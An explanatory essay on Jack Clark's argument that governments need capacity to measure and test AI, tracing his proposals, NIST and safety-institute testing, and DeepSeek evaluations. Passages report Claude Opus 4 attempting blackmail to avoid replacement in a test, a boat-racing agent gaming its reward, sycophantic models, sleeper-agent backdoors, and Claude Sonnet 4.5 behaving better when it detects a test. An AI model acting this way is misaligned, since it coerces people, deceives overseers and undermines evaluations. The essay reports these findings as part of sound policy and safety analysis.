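# Jack Clark's case for government capacity to measure and monitor AI

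## The 2021 proposal: what governments should measure, and why

Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research. Since 2021 he has argued that governments cannot govern AI well unless they can measure it themselves. This requires state capacity, meaning the staff, skills, tools and money to do the work. A government without it has to rely on companies to tell it what their AI systems can do and what harm they cause.

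Clark started out as a technology journalist, then joined OpenAI, where he became policy director before leaving to help found Anthropic. He also co-chaired the AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that collects data on AI research, performance and investment. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022), a statement to a US Senate committee, also lists a seat on the National AI Advisory Committee.

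Clark first set out the argument at length with Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published in August 2021, they proposed that governments build their own permanent systems for tracking what AI can do and how it affects society. Clark listed his Anthropic affiliation, and the two thanked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, among others for feedback, but they made the proposal in their own names, not the company's.

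### Why AI kept surprising governments

By 2021 several AI problems had caught governments unprepared. Private firms such as Clearview AI had spread facial recognition widely. Deepfakes had made video easy to fake, commercial vision and language systems showed harmful biases, and recommendation systems on YouTube and Facebook were drawing some users towards extremism. Whittlestone and Clark attributed much of the trouble to poor information. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had nothing comparable for AI. Instead they convened experts when a need arose, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard. They acknowledged in a footnote that an expert panel is sometimes the best method, for instance where very little is known, but noticing when one is needed takes continuous monitoring.

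The data for this kind of monitoring already existed. AI researchers constantly compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The best known in 2021 was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers also post their papers on open preprint servers, where anyone can count them. The technologies that surprised governments had been in research for more than a decade. The authors argue that an official who had followed the benchmarks for computer vision could have anticipated commercial face recognition and funded work on its biases earlier.

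That is easier to say in hindsight, because many research areas look promising and then stall. The paper's discussion of robotics includes an example. Amazon ran an annual contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017 and then dropped it. The authors understand that it did so because progress had disappointed the company. The paper gives no example of a government that identified the right area of AI in advance.

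### Measurement, monitoring and who should do them

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system does a task, how fairly it treats different groups of people, or how fast a type of application is spreading. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time to detect changes, for example by running the same accuracy test every quarter. A government that monitored many aspects of AI could also compare the trends. If AI for attacking computer systems were advancing much faster than AI for defending them, the government would have a reason to put money into defence.

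The authors want the core of this work done inside government because staff who sit close to policymakers are more likely to measure what policymakers need to know. Those staff also gain technical skill, so other departments can ask them for advice. A government that owns its tools can reuse them on new questions and depends less on outsiders. Universities and companies would still do part of the work under contract, especially where it takes deep expertise, but the government would set the objectives and keep the datasets, search tools and indexes. The authors contrast this with projects like the AI Index, which they observe tend to be based at institutions without a government's access to national data, some of which may not last.

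### What to measure, and what for

One part of the proposal is for governments to test AI systems already in use for bias, potential misuse and robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when conditions change. Where no good test existed, governments would create one. For example, a set of recordings in different regional accents would show whether speech recognition works for everyone who has to use it.

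The other target is new capabilities that are moving from research into use. Governments would count papers, follow benchmark scores and track the money, data and compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) that go into research. They could also study a field that matters to them closely. The authors suggest that Britain could assess the state of AI for medical diagnosis, work out where data from its National Health Service would help, and run competitions to speed up progress.

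Whittlestone and Clark list six uses for the results. Among these, governments could check whether products comply with regulation, and keep checking, since a vendor may change a system long after it passes its first test. They could publish rankings of the fairest systems, for instance, to help buyers and embarrass vendors that ranked poorly. They could also give more substance to the impact assessments that the European Union's proposed AI law would require for high-risk systems. Whittlestone and Clark warn that without government involvement, industry could set standards that let companies "mark their own work". Regulatory capture is the usual term for an industry shaping rules for its own benefit.

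A government could also use these measurements to compare its country's research strengths with those of other countries and to direct research funding better. A field with many papers but little progress on its benchmarks may be stuck and need targeted help. Rapid progress in a field with few papers suggests that extra funding would achieve a lot.

The remaining use is early warning, for which Whittlestone and Clark rely on compute. Their evidence is scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model gets better at predicting text along a smooth curve as its developers put more compute into training it. Whittlestone and Clark infer that the compute used to train a language model indicates its potential for benefit and harm. Large-scale training is expensive and happens mostly in private companies. So a government that knew where large amounts of compute were going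 would know who was likely to have a powerful system soon, before there was any product to test. Clark took his interest in compute to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs* reported that he would join its task force on how much compute governments need.

A scaling law predicts a model's average error at guessing text, which is too general a measure to show an official whether the model can write malicious software. Clark told the Senate in 2022 that models sometimes have capabilities their developers did not foresee. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which outside users discovered could do some basic programming. Compute can therefore help a government decide which developers to watch, but somebody still has to test the models to find out what they can do.

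### Face recognition as a worked example

The proposal's fullest example begins outside government, with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. In two existing test sets, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face on a scale of skin types that dermatologists use. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

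A failure of that size could go unnoticed partly because darker-skinned women make up only 4.4% of IJB-A, one of the older test sets. If a product misclassifies 34.7% of them, those errors add about 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate on IJB-A (0.044 × 0.347). In the parliamentary set, where darker-skinned women make up 21.3%, the same failure adds 7.4 points.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, went back to the three companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. Within seven months of the first audit all three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. (Whittlestone and Clark list all five companies under the 2018 audit, which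 is a slip.)

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency, then published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, from US visa, immigration, border and police records. It counted false positives, where the software matches two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two pictures of the same person. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces, although some Chinese algorithms had low rates for East Asians.

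Grother and colleagues also pointed out that *Gender Shades* had tested gender classification, which is a different task from recognising a particular person. Many people had cited the audit as if it covered both. Grother's study therefore extends the audit's question to a related technology and does not confirm the audit's numbers.

Whittlestone and Clark class both studies as periodic audits and want a continuous stream of results. The follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini is good evidence for their position. An official who relied on the original figures in the autumn of 2018 would have been wrong about IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and would have had no figure for Amazon. Continuous testing would cover each new version of a product and include companies that no auditor had thought to name. It would probably also keep pressure on companies to improve, since those that had improved were the ones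 whose results the first audit published.

NIST was closer to this than the 2021 paper implies. Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, already described their part of the programme as ongoing, with updates whenever new algorithms arrived, so "periodic" fits the demographic study better than the wider programme. NIST has since turned the demographic results into a running series too. Its *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, gives each algorithm's submission date and the ratio between its worst and best false positive rates across groups. Developers may submit a new algorithm every four months, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* (2016), a page the agency has kept up to date.

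NIST's testing still leaves out one part of the 2021 proposal. Developers choose which algorithms to submit, some of which are prototypes, and NIST states that it does not test the finished commercial products that contain them. A police force that buys such a product and uses it with its own cameras and settings may get different error rates. Grother and colleagues therefore advise owners to test their own algorithm on their own images.

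### Counting papers

Clark tried out the research side of the proposal a few months later with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *Measuring AI Development*, Clark, Miller and Gelles (2021) examined re-identification, the use of computer vision to recognise the same person in footage from different surveillance cameras. They chose 14 central papers and looked them up in a database that sorts most of the world's scientific literature into clusters of papers that cite each other. Twelve were in the same cluster, so they used that cluster's 3,282 papers from 2010 to 2020 to represent the field.

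The number of papers in the field grew by 40% a year on average, compared with 27% for AI as a whole. Chinese institutions accounted for 58% of the authors' country affiliations and American ones for 13%, compared with 27% and 16% across all of AI. Because more papers don't necessarily mean progress, Clark and colleagues also tracked scores on a difficult benchmark. The best score they recorded rose from 34 out of 100 in September 2018 to 69.4 in March 2021.

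A government worried about surveillance would want to know this, and three people worked it out from published material. In his 2022 testimony, Clark credited Chinese teams with 58% of "the top papers in the field", but the figure covers all the papers in the cluster, not just the top ones. The method also failed on image synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes, because the relevant papers were spread across several clusters. A footnote in CSET's *Upgrading AI Measurement for the 21st Century*, the report's introduction, describes an earlier US intelligence research programme called FUSE, which tried from 2010 to 2017 to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents.

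A more basic weakness is that a count of publications misses everything a company keeps to itself.

### Only what a customer can see

In 2021 Clark accepted that blind spot. A footnote in his paper with Whittlestone limits the whole scheme to regular analysis of what is on the market, and says governments would not seek information "beyond the information a standard customer could expect to get". Whittlestone and Clark say they are not asking for access to companies' internal intellectual property, but they don't explain why. The limit makes the proposal cheap and hard for companies to oppose, since a government needs no new legal power to buy a product and test it.

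They allow an exception for security. They write that some security monitoring will draw on classified data that only governments hold, or could involve companies and governments privately sharing confidential information about emerging threats. The paper has no procedure for this and leaves open whether a company could refuse.

Measuring only what a customer can see works well enough for testing face recognition products, but it is harder to reconcile with early warning. A customer cannot see how much compute a company is spending on its next model, and the proposed method of estimating this from research papers depends on companies continuing to publish. The scheme would also miss any model that a company uses only internally. Clark's later proposals go well beyond what a customer can see.

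### Pilot projects, and what would follow from doing nothing

Whittlestone and Clark recommend starting small. A government could give money to teams that already do similar work, or more ambitiously set up a new team or department. Their suggested pilots each answer a need that some policymaker already has:

| What policymakers need to know | Pilot project |
| --- | --- |
| Where harmful biases come from | Survey whom AI datasets leave out, then fund data to fill the gaps |
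| How competitive the country is | Analyse its research papers and technical results |
| How fast a sensitive field is moving | Hold competitions, for example to find flaws in common vision systems |
| How to speed up commercial progress | Fund better tests in commercially important areas |
| How AI may change jobs | Track its use for particular economic tasks |
| What harm AI is doing | Keep a national record of incidents |
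| Which sectors are adopting AI | Count the systems in use in each one |
| Whom to regulate | Track who controls the talent, data and compute |

The match between need and project matters because the authors' greatest fear was that a government might pay for a measurement body "that doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and whose findings inform no particular decision. Such a body could change nothing even if its technical work was excellent.

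They also predicted what would happen if governments did not act. Companies would exploit the lack of oversight to release AI products whose harms fall on other people, and governments would lack the tools to respond. Companies already knew far more about their systems than governments did, and that gap would widen. Products would catch policymakers by surprise, leading to hurried, imprecise laws. Others, most likely companies, would step in to fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests. They expected "some version" of all this "over the coming years", a loose forecast with no date and no threshold for how uninformed a law would have to be to count.

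### Do benchmarks measure the right thing?

Much of the proposal depends on benchmarks, which no longer distinguish good systems from better ones once most systems score close to the maximum. Clark and colleagues encountered this problem themselves. On VoxCeleb, a test of recognising speakers by voice, the best error rate fell from 7.8% in 2017 to 0.52% in 2021, and researchers had to look for a harder test. Systems approached the maximum score on GLUE, a set of language tests, so quickly that its makers replaced it with SuperGLUE, and scores on SuperGLUE soon approached the maximum too.

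Whittlestone and Clark have a reasonable answer to this part of the objection. Researchers had already made harder versions of ImageNet. One consists of natural photographs that are especially difficult for computer vision systems, and another of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the original objects. A government that tracked results on the old and new tests together would learn how far systems' robustness lagged behind their ability on ordinary photographs. Knowing when a test became too easy is also useful, because it dates a burst of progress. This approach requires somebody to keep building new tests as fast as the field advances, and Whittlestone and Clark want governments to pay for that work.

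The objection is also that a score may have little to do with what happens to people. *Catherine Aiken's Testimony Before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* makes a related complaint from within CSET, that the usual indicators have come to define progress in AI although they are "just steps along the path" to the economic, security and social benefits that people care about. Similarly, an error rate alone does not show what harm results from the errors, or how often. When NIST released its 2019 results, Patrick Grother explained that a false negative on a phone may mean its owner has to try again, while a false positive in a search of a large database puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

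In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark concede that measures and datasets will not be enough to assess AI's effects on society, and that researchers must also study how the systems interact with social forces. They still think a poor score is useful because it shows those researchers where to look. Of their pilot projects, the national record of incidents comes closest to counting harm directly, though it would contain only cases that someone noticed and traced to an AI system.

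## From paper to institutions, 2022 to mid-2025

### What Clark asked the Senate for

Clark made the argument to the US Senate Commerce Committee in September 2022. The month before, President Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which put more than $50 billion into chip manufacturing. It also gave NIST the job of building testbeds, shared facilities for testing AI systems. Congress still had to supply much of the money for the act's research programs.

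Clark recommended that Congress fund the act in full and pay for more measurement and monitoring of AI, at home and abroad, so that it would know whether the United States was ahead. He also recommended that Congress support the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public computing facility for academics, and pair it with the testbeds. His third recommendation was that Congress pay for better tests and benchmarks.

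Clark stressed to the senators what companies would gain from testing, whereas the 2021 paper had dwelt on what governments would learn. He said that outside tests give a company's developers an objective baseline for judging each new model, and that Anthropic tried to use every one it could find: "We really can't get enough of them." Testing would also make customers trust AI products more, much as safety standards help them trust cars, food and drugs. Clark suggested that NIST send out teams to learn where industry and academia lacked good tests, and then create the missing ones.

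Clark similarly wanted the research facility to let academics work close enough to the frontier to check what companies were doing. The compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold since the early 2010s, and few universities could afford to build or study models at that scale.

In the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024), Clark gives two answers that matter for his later positions. Senator Todd Young asked how the act would affect his work. Clark replied that Anthropic made many of its own evaluations (structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves) and that more public ones would help more companies build products. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had social media algorithms in mind, asked what a researcher would need to judge an AI system's effect on users. Clark said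 the researcher would need access to the system, freedom to run experiments on it, and some arrangement that let the work continue even if the findings were uncomfortable for the company. That is more than an ordinary customer gets, because a vendor can close a customer's account.

### The NIST budget

In April 2023, Anthropic asked Congress to fund part of this work. Its post *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) requested $15 million more for NIST's AI programmes than the year before, of which NIST had requested only $5 million. A longer memo, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), cites the 2021 paper and asks for 22 extra staff, about 11 of whom NIST had already requested. Anthropic calculated that this would double the number of people working on AI at the agency, which implies that NIST had about 22 at the time.

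The new staff would catalogue existing evaluations, check whether they were scientifically valid and design better ones. They would write standards for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems and for what developers should disclose about them. NIST could also build a testbed for large language models, patterned on its face recognition programme, where developers could catch risks before release and compare their models with the best available. The testbed too would be voluntary, so a developer with a worrying model could choose not to use it.

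Anthropic argued that "it's hard to manage what you can't measure" and called the idea "shovel ready", in contrast to proposals for new agencies or a pause in AI development. It added that measurement was not a complete solution and should accompany audits and legislation. The request was modest by NIST's past standards. According to the memo, the agency had sought a $25 million increase for AI for fiscal year 2021, and Congress had not fully funded any of its AI requests since the 2020 budget.

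In March 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million to establish a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that four senators had requested that sum to hire staff, speed up work on testing environments and fund research partnerships. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, Chuck Schumer called it a "down payment". But the same bill cut NIST's total budget from $1.65 billion to $1.46 billion, as MeriTalk reported, after a 2023 deal on the national debt capped spending. That cut was about nineteen times the institute's maximum funding, and the $10 million also had to cover NIST's duties under President Biden's executive order on AI. A joint letter from the Federation of American Scientists (2024) then urged Congress to grant NIST's next request, for $47.7 million more to advance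 AI research, standards and testing.

### Who knows, and who has power

Clark made the argument more political in a speech to the UN Security Council in July 2023, published as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*. He started from the fact that companies have the computers, data and capital to build powerful AI, and so decide how it develops. He asked the council to think of AI as a kind of labour that people can buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and argued that whoever supplies that labour will gain political influence.

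He then explained why governments were badly placed to respond. The European Union, China, the United States and Britain were all planning rules or initiatives that relied on testing AI systems, but there were no agreed standards for testing the most capable ones for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without such tests, governments struggle to write rules that hold developers to account, and developers have "an information advantage" in dealing with them. Clark warned that governments that did not invest in evaluation risked regulatory capture and "handing over the future to a narrow set of private sector actors".

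In a preface to the published speech, he wrote that even if researchers fully solved the safety problem, the concentration of power in AI companies could make society so unstable that the achievement might not mean much. He acknowledged that this view was controversial among people who work on AI safety.

Evaluation addresses only part of that worry. A government that can test Anthropic's model Claude knows what the model can do, but Anthropic still owns it and decides who may use it. Clark called for AI development to become "a shared endeavor across all parts of society", yet testing was the only policy he developed in the speech. The public computing facility he had recommended to the Senate fits his concern about power better because it would let people outside the companies build large models.

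In the meantime, lawmakers got much of their information from the companies. In January 2024, Clark was in Washington to pass on what Anthropic knew about AI, and he told Axios (2024), "We generally want to be quite honest brokers." A week later he testified to the House Science Committee as Anthropic's head of policy. The officials he briefed had little means of checking what he told them.

### Second thoughts about forecasts

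By 2024 Clark had become less sure of his own predictions. In 2019, when he worked at OpenAI, the company at first released only part of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It warned of misleading news articles, online impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. Looking back in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that all of these had happened, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and so far with less effect than he had expected. Probably the most disruptive use, generating low-grade text to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list.

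OpenAI's attempt to control GPT-2 by holding it back had not worked well either. Clark suspects it encouraged other groups to build and release similar models, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. Training costs also fell too quickly for restrictions to hold. By his rough estimate, which he doubled to be cautious, training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024.

He thought people in AI policy were poor at predicting when a harm would arrive and how severe it would be, so he concluded that they should back a few ideas that would be good in any future. He called policy "a ratchet" because governments rarely give power back, so the powers they gain from a mistaken forecast tend to stay. He had therefore grown uneasy about licences for AI developers, a worldwide halt to development, extra burdens on open-source models and new bureaucracies that could block releases. But he remained confident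 in one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI's capabilities and its effects on society.

Measurement suits this kind of doubt because people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still use the same test results. But it postpones the harder decision about whether to regulate. Clark conceded that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, but he named no test result that would show it was needed. He also didn't consider whether the ratchet applies to his own proposal, since a government testing body could grow into the kind of licensing authority he was wary of.

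A month before the essay appeared, Senator Cory Booker asked Clark what law he would propose to regulate AI. Clark's reply, which included the line "I think the greatest risk is us not using it", bothered some people concerned about catastrophic risks from the technology. One critic objected that Clark had made government use of AI his top priority without mentioning the danger of AI systems acting against human intentions. The critic thought Clark either cared little about this danger or was not being candid.

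The exchange took place on a panel at the 2024 Hill & Valley Forum, a private gathering of lawmakers and technology people, not at a congressional hearing. The transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power* shows that Clark asked for "a testing and measurement regime" just before the disputed line. Earlier he had said that tests should keep systems with dangerous national security uses off the market, and that existing law could mostly handle the rest. Measurement was therefore part of his answer, but the critic is right about the omission, which is harder to excuse because Booker had opened the panel by asking about fears of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). The regime Clark described to Booker would check "whether the technology is working", which is less than the tests for misuse and safety flaws he had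 urged on the Security Council.

### The British and American institutes

By then, governments had started to build testing bodies. Britain created a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, based on its vaccine taskforce, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's job was to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. TIME described it as the first body of its kind, later copied by the United States, Singapore and Japan. At a summit Britain hosted in November 2023, nine AI companies agreed to give such institutes access to models before release.

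The American institute dates from the same summit. Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* quotes NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, saying that the institute would develop "the measurement science needed" for trustworthy AI, which is close to what Clark had been asking for. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that her staff were building evaluations to run on new models before companies deployed them.

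Testing before release goes beyond the limit Clark had accepted in 2021, because it lets a government examine a model that customers cannot yet use. But it depended on companies keeping their promises. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 without giving the British institute time to test it first. AI Safety Newsletter, citing Politico, wrote that OpenAI and Meta had also failed to share models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Although Clark had spent years asking governments to test AI, he told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He said Anthropic was working with the institute on how such tests might work.

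That August, Anthropic signed an agreement with NIST. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, a statement to a House committee on competition with China, Clark (2025) describes it as a voluntary partnership in which Anthropic gets the government's expertise on threats and officials get an early view of new models. He says Anthropic keeps "full autonomy" over whether and when to release its models.

The American and British institutes soon used the arrangement to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran separate but complementary tests of the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and of its safety, and dates the public results to November 19. The tests showed that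 pre-release testing was feasible, though the public learned the results four weeks after the model came out. The institutes had no power to delay the release or to demand access to the next model.

Both bodies changed in 2025. In February Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). The government also announced a separate deal with Anthropic to help transform public services, which made it a partner of a company whose models it tests. By June the US Commerce Department had turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would keep the voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, including those of Chinese models.

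Clark welcomed this but wanted CAISI to look at more than security threats. He told the House committee about an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, and he asked for federal capacity to study such behaviour.

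### DeepSeek as a test case

In the same testimony, from June 2025, Clark gave an example of what a government can learn from evaluation. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, in January and an update, R1-0528, in May. Anthropic tested both on some of the evaluations it uses for its own models and judged each to be about six months behind the US frontier when it was released. Clark also told the committee that it could be possible to build "powerful AI", comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast made a six-month lead sound important, though he had distrusted dated forecasts of this kind a year earlier.

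In one evaluation, each model had to write code to speed up the training of another language model. A model that can do this could help its developers build the next one faster.

| Who wrote the code | Median increase in training speed |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 (October 2024) | 26.25% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 200% |
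| Experienced software engineer | 400% |

A 200% increase means training ran three times as fast as before, while the engineer made it run five times as fast. R1-0528 did worse than a Claude model seven months older, so on this task DeepSeek was more than six months behind.

Results were closer on ten hard exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. R1-0528 solved three on every attempt, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.6 beat it on six. On tests related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, DeepSeek's score rose only from about 17 to 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. But on the hardest questions in one evaluation about biological weapons, the R1 models did better than the newest Claude models. "About six months" is therefore a rough judgement based on tests with quite different results.

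Anthropic also tested how often the models refused to answer 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Representative Haley Stevens later told Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", but Claude refused only about half of these questions. In his written reply in *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) repeated the counts without correcting her. He also judged that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6, and that neither version of R1 had abilities that created "materially new national security risks".

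Clark concluded that governments need their own unpublished evaluations. Some public tests had suggested that R1-0528 was close to the frontier, but a developer can train a model to do well on published tests. In 2022 he had asked the Senate for more public evaluations. The two requests are compatible, since companies need tests to practise on and governments also need some that those companies haven't used.

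Keeping tests secret also prevents others from rerunning them, so the committee could not check these results that way. The results came from Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, which chose the tests, ran them and reported the scores. Anthropic was also asking the same committee for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would make it harder for DeepSeek to catch up. In the testimony's favour, it does include a result on which DeepSeek came out ahead. CAISI could have checked the findings with its own tests, and needed no agreement with DeepSeek, because the company had put the models on the open internet.

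Even a well-equipped government would miss some risks. Clark cited Anthropic's 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, as evidence that testing can fail to reveal certain risks. He inferred that the public also needs to be able to trust developers, although the programme began as a way to rely on them less.

In September 2025 Clark asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently. It had grown out of an executive order, and a law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish. He also asked for staff who understood both national security and AI, and for more access to classified computing, so that CAISI could test powerful models without exposing its methods. He wrote that Anthropic's security expertise was "limited relative to the federal government". He wanted CAISI to evaluate all frontier systems before they spread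 widely, but he did not ask Congress to require developers to submit them.

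## The October 2025 essay and the dispute over it

The month after asking Congress to make CAISI permanent, Clark made a much more personal case to AI insiders. He gave the talk *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in Import AI on 13 October 2025. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. But he said that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

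### Why Clark was both optimistic and afraid

Clark used "optimism" to mean the expectation that developers can build artificial general intelligence and may do so soon, whether or not the results are good. He based this expectation on what he had seen more compute achieve since 2012, when a neural network trained on more data and compute than earlier systems easily won the ImageNet contest. Compute also let the program AlphaGo practise enough to beat the best human Go player, and it drove OpenAI's successive GPT models. Clark saw no technical obstacle ahead. He said the leading laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year and would spend hundreds of billions the next.

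That spending shows how firmly the laboratories believed the forecast, not that it was right. Clark also gave no date, unlike in his June testimony. The journalist Ingram (2025) observed in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that Clark reached no firm conclusion about how imminent the danger was. Capabilities have kept rising since then. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes "striking advances" in fields from mathematics to coding over the following year.

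Clark's fear starts from how developers make these systems. He thinks developers grow them more than design them, setting the starting conditions for training that produces something too complex for anyone to have planned. Developers then run tests to find out what they have made. This connects the speech to his older argument, because if nobody can infer a model's abilities from its design, people have to measure them.

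He also fears that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended. His example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which he and Amodei described an experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, with the game's score as the reward. CoastRunners gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the system still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

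Clark told his audience that a language model trained to be helpful is in the same position, since developers can only reward something that tends to go along with helpfulness. The same issue of his newsletter has some evidence for this from researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as higher in quality, so a developer who trains a model on users' ratings may well be rewarding flattery.

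The boat example also shows that measurements can mislead, a point Clark did not make. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games because it assumed that the score reflected racing ability. Anyone who looked only at the score would have ranked this system above human players, although it never finished the race. A government that relies on benchmarks can likewise mistake a high score for the ability it is supposed to measure.

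Finally, Clark worried that AI would start to design its successors. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code were already speeding up the laboratories' programmers and writing substantial parts of the software used to train later models. He called this "AI that improves bits of the next AI" and said it was not yet self-improving AI. By September 2026, AI systems had begun to automate more of the work of building themselves, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Customers cannot observe any of this because it happens before there is a product to buy.

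### "Force us to share"

Clark concluded that AI experts should spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time asking what worries them. He named labour groups, social groups and religious leaders as people to ask, and described a relative's nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a robot car. He argued that people should then demand information relevant to their worries. Those anxious about jobs should force companies to share economic data, and those anxious about mental health or child safety should force them to monitor their platforms for harm and share the results. Those anxious about misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from what people want) should force them to publish details of any misalignment.

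Clark expected some kind of crisis that would give policymakers political cover for drastic measures. He wanted transparency rules, meaning legal duties to publish or report such information, in place before then. The 2021 paper had given much the same reason for acting early.

Much else had changed since the 2021 proposal, in which officials decided what to measure and looked only at what a customer could see. In the speech, the public makes the demands and the data comes from inside the companies.

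The companies would also do the measuring, which is a weakness. The speech gives government testers no role, so a company could leave out whatever embarrassed it, a risk Clark had raised in 2021. He still supported government testing, as his September letter about CAISI shows, but he did not explain how officials would check what companies disclosed.

### Creatures that notice tests

Clark wrote in a preamble to the published version that whether AI systems are truly self-aware is "not load-bearing at all" for his views, although calling AI a "creature" seems to assume that it is conscious. The question had come up in the discussion after the talk. He is scared by complex behaviour that developers can neither fully explain nor predict, and equally so if the model is only acting like a person.

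The reply works for most of the speech, since the boat could go wrong without having an inner life. But Clark also said that an "increasingly self-aware" system will "surely eventually" think about how it might want to be designed. He could restate this as a prediction about behaviour, but he would then need evidence that the behaviour will "surely" occur, and he gave none.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents the opposing view, that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of. It argues that seeing AI as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate at present nor useful for understanding AI's effects on society. Someone who agrees could still want companies to publish data on jobs or child safety, since those requests don't depend on what AI is.

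Clark's own evidence poses a harder problem for him. He cited signs of "situational awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had just released, and such awareness can include noticing a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, evaluators at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research all found the model better at this than its predecessors. When it recognised a test, it generally behaved "unusually well". Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives its recognition rate as 58%, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave the rest of the time.

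The results still have some value. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had also improved on tests it could not distinguish from ordinary use. He concluded that test recognition explained some of the improvement but probably not most of it.

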